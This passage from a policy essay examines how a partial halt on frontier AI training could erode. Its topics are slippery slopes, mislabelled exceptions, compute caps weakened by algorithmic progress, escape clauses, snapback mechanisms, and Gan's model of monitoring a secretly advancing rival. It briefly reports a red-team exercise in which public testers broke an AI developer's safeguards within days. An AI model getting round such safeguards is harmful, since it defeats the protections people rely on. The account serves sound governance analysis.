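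A line that is easy to recognise can still be in the wrong place. A rule permitting every protein model would be simple, but it would also permit models that could help design dangerous viruses. The line between inference and training is also unclear during reinforcement learning, which involves both.

Schelling thinks obvious stopping places matter most between enemies who can hardly talk to each other, and that they still matter, but less, in open negotiations. Countries largely followed the detailed Geneva rules on prisoners and hospitals during the Second World War, partly because they had agreed on the rules beforehand. A treaty on AI could have long definitions too. It would most need a simple line after somebody had broken the rules, when, Schelling warns, the parties may not find a new limit in time. They should therefore agree in advance which stricter limit applies if the current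 one fails.

### How one permission brings the next

A slippery slope argument is usually a claim that one decision will lead to a worse one. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) examines how this could happen in law and politics. Volokh, a law professor, counts as a slippery slope any case where a decision that a person might like makes others materially more likely to make one that the person opposes. Even if a sensible person could distinguish the two decisions, the first could still lead to the second unless other voters, judges and legislators draw the line in the same place.

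The first step can make the second easier. Volokh's example is gun registration, which would give the police a list of whose homes to search if the government later banned guns. After a halt on AI, permission for medium-sized training runs would keep data centres running and engineers in practice, so ending the halt completely would take little more than official approval.

Permission can also change attitudes, since people often assume that what is legal is acceptable. If several licensed runs cause no visible harm, the public may conclude that larger ones are safe too, although a short clean record is weak evidence about rare disasters. But these changes in attitude are hard to predict. Volokh's *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes* quotes the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who wanted a total gun ban and hoped that a ban on assault weapons would prepare the public for it. Congress banned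 assault weapons in 1994 but let the ban expire ten years later.

Third, a partial lifting creates beneficiaries who can lobby for more. In *Political Power Slippery Slopes*, Volokh imagines a law that permits marijuana sales but not marijuana advertising. Legal sales would bring a multibillion-dollar industry into the open, and that industry could then lobby for the right to advertise. Licensed AI companies would have similar reasons to lobby for a higher ceiling. They might still want to keep licensing, because it would protect them from new competitors. In that case, the slide would leave the same few companies with stronger models.

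Finally, some people may prefer either extreme to the compromise. Suppose a legislature of 100 members has these groups:

| Group | Members | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 20 | Full halt | Partial lifting | Full lifting |
| Moderate | 25 | Partial lifting | Full halt | Full lifting |
| Equal treatment | 20 | Full halt | Full lifting | Partial lifting |
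| Impatient | 35 | Full lifting | Partial lifting | Full halt |

The third group wants nobody to train frontier models, but thinks that if some companies may, all should be allowed to. In a direct vote, the full halt beats a full lifting by 65 to 35. But a partial lifting beats the full halt by 60 to 40, and a full lifting then beats the partial one by 55 to 45. Two votes therefore lead to a full lifting, even though 65 members prefer the full halt. In theory they could vote the halt back in, but by then developers might have trained models that no vote could remove.

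Volokh notes that people can reject a good first step because they fear the second. A firm barrier to further steps can reduce that fear. Gun owners with a secure constitutional right to their guns, for example, can accept registration with less fear of a ban. Supporters of a halt might likewise accept an exception for medical models if every further step needed the consent of all the main parties. The draft by Scher and colleagues has such a barrier, since the United States and China can each veto a change. In *Reacting to the Possibility of Slippage*, Volokh also suggests coupling one proposal with another. A government could permit driving systems and, in the same law, reduce the number of chips that anyone may run without monitoring.

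These barriers also obstruct justified loosening, and states that no longer support a treaty can leave it. It is unclear how often governments will need the barriers. Volokh shows that slides are possible, mostly with hypothetical cases based on real controversies, but does not measure how often they happen. He expects few slides where voters are rational, have time to study each decision, and like each option less the further it is from their favourite. He also acknowledges that slides can go in either direction. OpenAI tightened its rules after its restarts in 2026 because the first versions had failed.

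### Relabelling work to fit the exception

Trade law shows how firms choose between exceptions. Under world trade rules, a government that uses the ordinary escape clause to protect an industry from imports has to compensate the exporting country. If the industry instead complains of dumping, meaning that foreign firms are selling at unfairly low prices, the government can protect it without compensation. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, report that other scholars call such complaints a poor man's escape clause.

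AI developers would also look for the label with the fewest requirements. If a "medical" model needed a full audit of its training data but a "safety evaluation" needed only a short form, more developers would call their projects safety evaluations. Governments can reduce this incentive by requiring the same evidence for every exception and by classifying a system by its data and test results, whatever the developer calls it. A developer that mislabels a project could lose all its permits.

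Careful classification has a price. Suppose an authority receives 1,000 applications a year, and 50 of them are general models under a narrow label. Its reviewers catch 80% of these and wrongly reject 10% of the honest applications:

- Disguised general models: 40 rejected, 10 approved
- Honest applications: 95 rejected, 855 approved

Ten general models pass the test, yet 95 of the 135 rejected applicants did nothing wrong. Those 95 will complain, with good reason, and their complaints will put pressure on the authority to relax its test.

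A compromise can fail simply because its rules are hard to apply. Volokh writes in *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes* that the US Supreme Court came within one vote of ending the obscenity exception to free speech, partly because judges found the test so hard to apply. An authority could avoid some classification errors by starting with fields that are easy to classify, such as weather forecasting, and hiring enough reviewers before it adds harder fields.

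### How a fixed compute cap weakens

Developers can also obey a compute cap exactly and still build ever stronger models. If better algorithms make training *g* times as efficient each year, a cap of *C* has this effective size after *t* years:

effective compute = *C* × *g*ᵗ

Effective compute here means the amount of computation that the original methods would need for the same result. The table starts from a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP:

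| Time since the cap began | Efficiency grows 3 times a year | Efficiency grows 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 years | 9 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 years | 2.7 × 10²⁵ (27 times the cap) | 2.2 × 10²⁶ (216 times the cap) |

The gap between the two columns shows how much depends on the rate of efficiency gains, which nobody knows precisely. Scher and colleagues cite a trend of threefold gains a year. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that efficiency had doubled about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Over three years, that interval implies a gain of between about 6 and 147 times. The table's rate of sixfold a year is slightly above the interval, but the estimate left out gains from post-training.

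A halt would probably slow these gains, because fewer people would work on better methods and nobody could legally test them in very large runs. If progress went half as fast, three years would bring gains of 5 or 15 times instead of 27 or 216. Progress may also be slower for small models in general. Gundlach and colleagues argued in 2025 that much of the measured improvement came from methods whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. If so, past trends overstate what developers could achieve under a low cap.

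The drift also affects runs below 10²² FLOP, which the draft by Scher and colleagues leaves unmonitored. A run just under that line would match one at today's upper limit after about two years and seven months with sixfold annual gains, or a little over four years with threefold gains.

Governments could lower the cap each year to match improvements in training methods. Inspectors could measure those improvements by training a small reference model with the newest approved methods and comparing the compute it takes with what older methods need. But developers would have a reason to hide their best methods from inspectors, and each reduction would ban work that companies had been doing legally.

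A falling cap also becomes impossible to enforce eventually. After three years of sixfold annual gains, the cap would have to be about 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, which sixteen H100 chips can reach in roughly three days. A compute cap therefore works for only a limited time unless governments also restrict research on training methods, as Scher and colleagues propose, or reduce the number of chips outside monitored sites.

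### Would a rigid halt collapse sooner?

These countermeasures mostly make a halt stricter. Research on other treaties suggests that strictness can backfire, because governments refuse to join agreements they cannot adjust or leave them when circumstances change.

Rosendorff and Milner make this argument about escape clauses, which let a country suspend some of its obligations without breaking the agreement. In their model, two countries negotiate a penalty for using the clause and then trade for many years. In some years, domestic industries unexpectedly press for protection. A country under strong pressure can suspend its obligations, pay the penalty and return to normal afterwards. The other country tolerates this because it may need the clause itself one day.

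The size of the penalty is crucial. For a simplified example, suppose a government gains 2 points from breaking the rules in an ordinary year and 8 in a bad one, and that quitting the agreement costs it 6 points in lost cooperation:

| Penalty | Ordinary year | Bad year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | Uses the clause, gains 1 | Uses the clause, gains 7 |
| 4 points | Obeys the rules | Uses the clause, gains 4 |
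| 7 points | Obeys the rules | Quits, gains 2 (the clause would bring only 1) |

The penalty has to be high enough to restrain governments but low enough that they don't leave the agreement at the first serious crisis.

Time limits offer a different kind of flexibility. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, Koremenos (2005) argues that states may refuse to commit if they expect circumstances to change what an agreement is worth to them, and that a limited duration insures them against such changes. In a random sample of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security, she found that states chose limited durations more often when they faced more uncertainty.

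*The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos, 2020) reports that more than 80% of the economic agreements in its sample and just over half of the environmental ones have an end date. The average agreement has a withdrawal clause but no escape clause. Rosendorff and Milner, by contrast, held that states use end dates and planned renegotiation less than escape clauses. The difference is probably because Rosendorff and Milner were writing mainly about trade.

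Restrictions with an end date can be extended. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos, 2001) uses the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a case study. The treaty came into force in 1970 for 25 years, after which its members had to decide whether to continue it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. Some states that would not have accepted a permanent treaty in 1970 could accept one after seeing how it worked.

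This is a good case for some flexibility in an AI halt, but the evidence is indirect. Rosendorff and Milner's result comes from a formal model with two identical countries. Koremenos's data show which terms states choose, not whether flexible treaties last longer. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* adds that a state expecting to grow stronger gives something up by accepting terms that make leaving harder. Such a state may want flexibility so that it can demand a better deal later, which would not make the halt more stable.

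Returning to the rules is also harder in AI than in trade, because a government can remove a temporary tariff but can't undo a training run. Rosendorff and Milner note that some arms control agreements, such as those from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, have no escape clause. An AI treaty could reasonably have one for steps that are easy to reverse, such as running more copies of an approved model during an epidemic. The treaty should not let a state train a model above the limit in exchange for accepting a penalty.

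### Finke's study of relaxation conditions

Finke's July 2026 study applies this kind of reasoning to a cap on training compute. Finke examined earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer. None sets conditions for ending the treaty entirely, and most only have rules for how a single state may leave.

Finke proposes four criteria for judging a relaxation condition:

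- **Accuracy:** whether it reflects a real fall in risk, even when companies try to satisfy it without making AI safer.
- **Verifiability:** whether all parties can agree that developers have met it.
- **Preservation of sovereignty:** whether states keep enough freedom to change course.
- **Precedent:** whether similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

Accuracy comes first in Finke's ranking, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The order depends on assumptions about the parties, in particular that they fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Finke then rates seven options:

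| Condition for loosening | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition at all | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
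| Conditions to follow later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

These ratings are one researcher's judgement, and some are debatable. The "medium" accuracy rating for an incident-free period seems too high. Finke concedes that a quiet period under restrictions may be weak evidence of safety without them. Somebody who wanted the halt to continue could also cause incidents on purpose.

Only progress in preparedness (safety research and society's ability to cope with AI) gets a high rating for accuracy, but nobody has yet defined how much progress is enough. Finke describes one set of safeguards that testers attacked for about 3,000 hours. They got harmful answers in many cases, but no tester got them on all ten test questions. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that accepted the first result would have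 loosened its restrictions too early.

Finke therefore recommends that states impose the cap first and agree on the conditions later. The model is the Vienna Convention of 1985, which committed countries to study the ozone layer and led to binding limits in the Montreal Protocol two years later. Unlike in the ozone case, the limits on AI would apply from the start. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions for relaxing them, covering uncontrolled AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

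A state could also withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke chose this period because a country outside the agreement might acquire enough chips to catch up and start building a data centre, and the fastest known construction of a frontier data centre took about four months. If every country able to build frontier AI had joined, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

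Deferring the conditions is sensible, because experts may know much more after five years of research. The plan's weakness is that the restrictions end unless the parties agree on conditions or an extension, so a state that wants a full lifting only has to keep refusing both.

At the threefold annual rate, effective compute under a fixed cap would also grow 243-fold in the five years before anyone decided whether to loosen the cap. The new organisation would therefore need the power to lower the cap during those years, as well as to propose conditions for raising it.

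### Permitted lists, total caps and expiry dates

A rule can either list what it forbids or forbid everything except a list of exemptions. When drug laws listed banned substances, chemists evaded them for years by slightly changing a molecule, and European authorities were detecting about a hundred new substances a year in the mid-2010s. In 2016 Britain instead banned the supply of nearly all psychoactive substances and exempted a short list, including alcohol, nicotine and caffeine. Shops largely stopped selling the new drugs openly, although street dealers took over some of the trade.

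A list of permitted AI systems would have the same advantage. A new type of model would stay forbidden until officials had considered it, and the developer would have to make the case for adding it. But the list would be slow to include useful inventions. It would work best if each entry described the training data, tools and access to weights as well as the system's purpose.

Governments can also cap the total compute allowed under an exception. If all medical projects shared 10²⁵ FLOP a year, each new project would leave less for the others, so existing users would have a reason to report competitors that did not qualify. Critical uses of methyl bromide were capped this way, and they shrank, though better substitutes also helped. Users could still lobby together for a higher cap, and algorithmic progress would let them do more with the same amount of compute.

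The effect of an expiry date depends on whether it applies to a restriction or a permission. The American ban on assault weapons ended on its expiry date because Congress did not renew it. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, allowed a single extension of up to five years. The two countries used it in 2021, and the treaty expired in February 2026. If a permission expires, the restriction returns without anyone having to act.

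After a halt, it would therefore be safer to put end dates on the permissions but not on the halt itself. Renewal can still become routine, as it did with the emergency permits for neonicotinoids, so it should require fresh evidence and approval from someone other than the government that benefits.

### What Iran's "snapback" shows about automatic return

Some agreements go further and restore restrictions automatically when a party breaks the terms. The best-known example is the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the UN Security Council lifted sanctions in return. Normally, Russia or China could have vetoed any attempt to restore the sanctions. To prevent this, the negotiators agreed that if a party to the deal reported a serious violation, the old sanctions would return unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days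 to continue the relief. Any permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that resolution.

The United States tried to use the snapback in 2020, two years after leaving the deal. Most Council members said it no longer had the right, and the attempt failed. On 28 August 2025, Britain, France and Germany, which were still parties, gave notice of a violation. A resolution to continue the relief received only four of the fifteen votes on 19 September. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the decision by six months also received four. The sanctions returned on 28 September.

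The legal mechanism worked as its designers intended, but the Europeans used it very late. Iran had been exceeding the deal's limits since 2019. By June 2025 inspectors estimated that it had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, when the deal allowed no more than 3.67%. The Europeans had hesitated for years, partly because restoring all the sanctions would probably destroy what was left of the deal. They acted only weeks before their right to do so expired in October. Rosendorff and Milner's point about penalties applies here too, because governments will rarely use a remedy that harms them too much until the agreement is nearly lost.

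Reimposing the sanctions also did not restore the earlier situation. Russia and China refused to recognise the renewed sanctions, and Iran abandoned an inspection arrangement it had made that September. Iran's scientists kept what they had learned about enrichment.

An AI treaty could improve on this design by restoring restrictions gradually. A first serious violation might suspend new training runs for 30 days, and a second might lower the cap for everyone in the same category. Inspectors could trigger these steps when a test gave a specified result, and only cancelling them would require a vote. Governments would hesitate less over a 30-day suspension than over ending a whole agreement. False alarms would still do harm, so the treaty would need a quick appeals process.

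An automatic return to the halt would also need control over the chips. If inspectors can switch off a data centre, training there stops even if a government rejects the decision. Otherwise, the return depends on the cooperation of the state that broke the rules. Even with control over the chips, copied weights and new know-how would remain. The safest permissions to grant under a snapback rule are therefore those that leave little behind when they end, such as inference on guarded servers.

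## Could a partial halt last between rival states?

Restoring limits after a violation helps only if the other state finds out in time. If chips build up during a training freeze, a secret advance that would once have taken a year might take six months, leaving the other state less time to notice and respond.

Other permitted work can have a similar effect. Revenue from inference pays for more chips, safety research keeps engineers in practice, and developing narrow systems gives a data centre a legitimate reason to run training jobs. Each of these permissions may shorten the response window even if it is harmless in itself.

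### How a follower catches up with a paused leader

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) how quickly this window could shrink. In the scenario, a leading country and a follower six months behind both pause, and then the follower secretly resumes.

The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which is learning from the leader's existing work. Diffusion slows as the gap closes, because less remains to copy. The follower therefore needs 12 months to close a six-month gap.

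In Gan's main example, computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause. Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so it doubles every 12 months. After *t* months, the follower's monthly progress is then:

progress = *a* × 2^(*t*/12) × *p* + *δ* × gap

Here *a* is the follower's initial research speed, *p* measures how much its current models help with research, and *δ* is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month. Gan sets *δ* at 10.6%, and diffusion initially supplies 81% of the follower's progress.

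If the follower's own research speed stayed constant, the catch-up time would be:

catch-up time = ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *δ*

In this formula, *u* is the initial ratio of diffusion to own research. If diffusion initially contributes four times as much as own research and closes 10% of the gap each month, the follower catches up in ln(5) ÷ 0.1, or about 16 months, even though its original lag was only eight months.

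With growing compute, the catch-up time depends on when the follower starts to cheat:

| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months |
| 6 | 10.3 months |
| 12 | 8.6 months |
| 18 | 7.1 months |
| 24 | 5.7 months |

The gap in capability is the same in every row, so a government that watched only its rival's best model would miss the change. Suppose a treaty requires inspectors to detect violations within a year. If the follower starts cheating at month 12 and inspectors find out ten months later, they have met the requirement, but the follower has already overtaken the leader. If the leader needs a month or two to restart its own programme, it also has less time to respond than the catch-up time.

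### What monitoring must achieve and what it may cost

Gan then asks whether both countries would choose to keep the agreement. The main example gives each country these payoffs:

| Outcome for a country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the rival advances | 0.6 |

Both countries prefer a shared pause to a race, but each would do even better by cheating undetected. If inspectors discover the cheating in time, the other country restarts development and the cheater gets only the race payoff of 1.0.

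Let *m* be the average number of findings per month that monitoring would produce about a secret programme, and *w* the response window in months. The chance of a timely finding is 1 − e^(−*mw*). Cheating does not pay on average if:

*m* ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) ÷ (2.5 − 1.0)] ÷ *w* = 0.383 ÷ *w*

A shorter window therefore requires more monitoring. Each country pays 27*m* for it, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 points it gains by pausing instead of racing:

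*m* ≤ 1.5 ÷ 27 = 0.0556

Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 6.89 months (0.383 ÷ 0.0556). The follower's catch-up time falls below this minimum after month 18.9. At month 24, each country would lose 1.8 points from enough monitoring to deter cheating, which is more than it gains from the agreement.

Deterrence in this sense is fairly weak. At the start of the pause, the cheapest sufficient monitoring would catch only 32% of secret advances in time. That makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a 68% failure rate would hardly reassure a government that feared its rival's success. By Gan's formula, reducing the failure rate to 10% would take about 3.5 times as much monitoring as either country would pay for.

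### When the agreement's time runs out

Changing one assumption at a time moves the date considerably:

| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do matched, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
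| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader could also cheat faster as its compute grows | 12.4 |
| The follower has the leader's compute and learns nothing from it | Never |

The pause in the example lasts 36 months. From month 31.8 on, it would end before a secret advance could succeed, so the model no longer applies, but this does not mean the pause would collapse then. "Supportable" means only that both countries could rationally cooperate. They might still race because each expects the other to.

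None of these dates is a forecast. Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost, and took the six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgements. Compute growth and the monitoring cost affect the date most. If the leader expected to win 55% of the control over AI in a race, rather than 50%, the follower would gain less from cooperating, and the date would move to month 10.8.

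A higher assumed risk of catastrophe can delay the start of an agreement. Gan's payoffs assume a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race, but the simulations behind the model produce a figure of 80%. At that level, the leading country would rather keep waiting than race, so its threat to restart is not credible. Safety research during the pause makes racing less dangerous, and cooperation becomes supportable only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

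The model also treats being overtaken as decisive. Even if the follower cheated from the first day and the leader waited the full 36 months, the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A government that cared only about reaching that goal first would have less reason to fear losing the lead temporarily.

The direction of the result is therefore more reliable than the dates. Whenever a secret programme can draw on more compute each month, the same inspections give less protection.

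### Which permissions would lengthen an agreement?

Gan does not compare separate permissions for chips, inference and narrow systems, so the following conclusions about how each might matter are inferences from the model's equations.

Growth in compute is the most damaging thing to permit. If the follower's compute stopped growing when the pause began, Gan's equation gives a catch-up time of about 15 months, however late the follower started to cheat. A cap on chips could therefore help a long agreement more than a ban on using existing chips to serve customers. Better training methods could still shorten the catch-up time, which is one reason to restrict research on them as well.

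Allowing safety research is the exception most likely to help a partial halt last. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, the risk of catastrophe falls from 2.3% to 1.6% if the follower does as much safety research as the leader. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10% risk assumed in the game, which makes cooperation slightly more valuable and cheating less tempting. A window of 5.44 months is then enough, and the last date at which the agreement can be supported moves from month 18.9 to month 25.5. The agreement still lasts longer than in the main example if checking the safety work raises monitoring costs by up to 27%.

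This benefit depends on safety research never making models more capable. But a method for understanding a model might also show how to train a better one. A treaty should therefore permit only agreed projects on monitored chips, with results that both sides can inspect.

Exceptions for narrow systems and inference affect the agreement partly through the cost of monitoring, because inspectors have to tell these uses apart from forbidden training. If an exception raised that cost by 10%, the date after which the agreement is no longer supportable would move from month 18.9 to about month 16. If it raised the cost by about three quarters, the agreement would not be supportable even at the start. An exception that looks cheap to the company using it may add a lot to the cost of monitoring, so governments should prefer exceptions that inspectors can check easily.

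### Losses that governments cannot reverse

Cheaper monitoring can extend the agreement in Gan's model. *The Closing Window*, a 2026 paper by Peter Barnett of MIRI, considers changes that may be much harder to correct. It describes 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how reversible each is.

Several of them could begin with work that a partial halt allows. The permissions below are examples, and the ratings are Barnett's:

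| Permitted activity | How it could weaken restraint | Reversing the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Selling chips | Too many end up where nobody can track them | Difficult |
| Research on training across several sites | Developers combine small clusters that each escape monitoring | Difficult |
| Research on better algorithms | Small clusters become enough to train dangerous models | Almost impossible |
| Training close to the limit | A developer creates a dangerous model by mistake | Almost impossible |
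| Everyday use of AI | Society depends on it and resists further limits | Difficult |

Once a dangerous model exists, a partial halt becomes harder to verify, even if the developer never releases the model. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a single cluster of only a few can run it, so inspectors would have to watch small data centres as well as large ones. Deleting the model would not be enough to reassure a rival, because ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines and nobody knows how to prove that all of them are gone.

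Like Scher and colleagues, Barnett would allow unmonitored inference only while no existing model is catastrophically dangerous. Barnett counts models that can automate AI research as dangerous in this way. Once such models existed, rules restricting human researchers would achieve much less.

Until then, Barnett favours continued inference because it makes a halt easier to accept, although growing dependence on AI would make any later restriction politically harder. Limiting new uses in areas such as the military or electricity supply might reduce this dependence while preserving most of the benefit.

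The paper does not estimate how likely any of these losses is, and its author belongs to an organisation that wants a halt. But it makes a good case for acting before the danger is certain. Nobody knows, for example, how many untracked chips would be too many. Governments could already record where chips are, steer small customers towards renting computing power instead of owning it, and pay for research on how to tell inference from training. They could still decide later whether a halt was justified.

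### Could Plan A's five-year hold survive?

In Plan A, governments hold AI at about the level of the best human experts from 2035 to 2040. Gan argues that cheaper monitoring, faster responses and verified safety commitments would determine whether such a pause continues past its scheduled end.

Five years is a long time compared with the main example. If compute kept doubling every six months, Gan's equation implies that after four years the follower could catch up in about two months. For the agreement to remain supportable until then, monitoring would have to cost roughly 70% less than in the example.

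Gan's estimate of two months is far shorter than the decade or more that Plan A estimates a secret project would need, partly because Gan's follower only has to overtake the leader's paused models, a much smaller achievement than gaining a decisive advantage. Gan's follower also keeps adding compute, whereas under Plan A auditors would watch nearly all chips and a secret project would have to rely on hidden ones.

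Other features of Plan A make the hold harder to sustain. Its shared ceiling would leave the United States and China nearly equal, so neither country would have the protection of a lead. Gan finds that if two equal countries consider a 12-month lead decisive, they can sustain cooperation only until month 12.4. If they consider a six-month lead enough, they cannot sustain an agreement at all. Plan A's hold also comes later than Gan's pause, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering. In the model, the same amount of compute produces research ten times as fast by the time AI surpasses human scientists, so a secret project might move very quickly once it began.

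Critics also worry that somebody doing open research under Plan A might discover and publish a method efficient enough to train a dangerous model on modest hardware. Supporters reply that most algorithmic improvements help only with a great deal of computing power. This makes such a discovery less likely, but governments could not withdraw it once it was public.

Some critics would rather dismantle much of the chip industry. In Gan's model this would stop the clock, but it could make a hidden stock more valuable, because a secret project with 100,000 chips matters more if the other side no longer has millions with which to respond. The more defensible compromise is probably to stop the growth in chips before the hold begins and keep the existing ones in audited data centres. Without such a cap, five years looks too long for a hold between nearly equal rivals.

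### Where talks between the United States and China stood in late 2026

By late November 2026, the US and Chinese governments were discussing AI risks but had not announced any limit on training. China's commerce ministry said the two sides held their first AI dialogue in September, during trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After President Xi Jinping visited Washington that month, both sides announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which promised another exchange by or in November.

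On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to share good practice for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also notes that President Trump was reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree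 on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", but the other accounts do not confirm this. It is also unclear whether the dialogue promised for November took place as a separate meeting.

The incident channel could still help a future halt. In Gan's main example, each month of delay in responding brings the last supportable date forward by about four months. A quick explanation might help a government tell an accident from a secret advance. But the channel depends on each side reporting its own problems. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share. None of the announced steps would let either country's inspectors into the other's data centres.

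Meanwhile, the dispute over chips has grown. On 16 November, three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* describes this as an attempt to stop Chinese firms from using American chips in data centres abroad. Such controls may lengthen the response window by slowing the follower. In Gan's model, a 25% cut in the follower's own research speed extends its initial catch-up time from 12 to 13.5 months. But the controls give China another reason to distrust a treaty that would freeze its disadvantage.

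CNA adds that the Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, which may make it harder for Trump to deliver what he promises. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most the current relationship allows. He argues that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.
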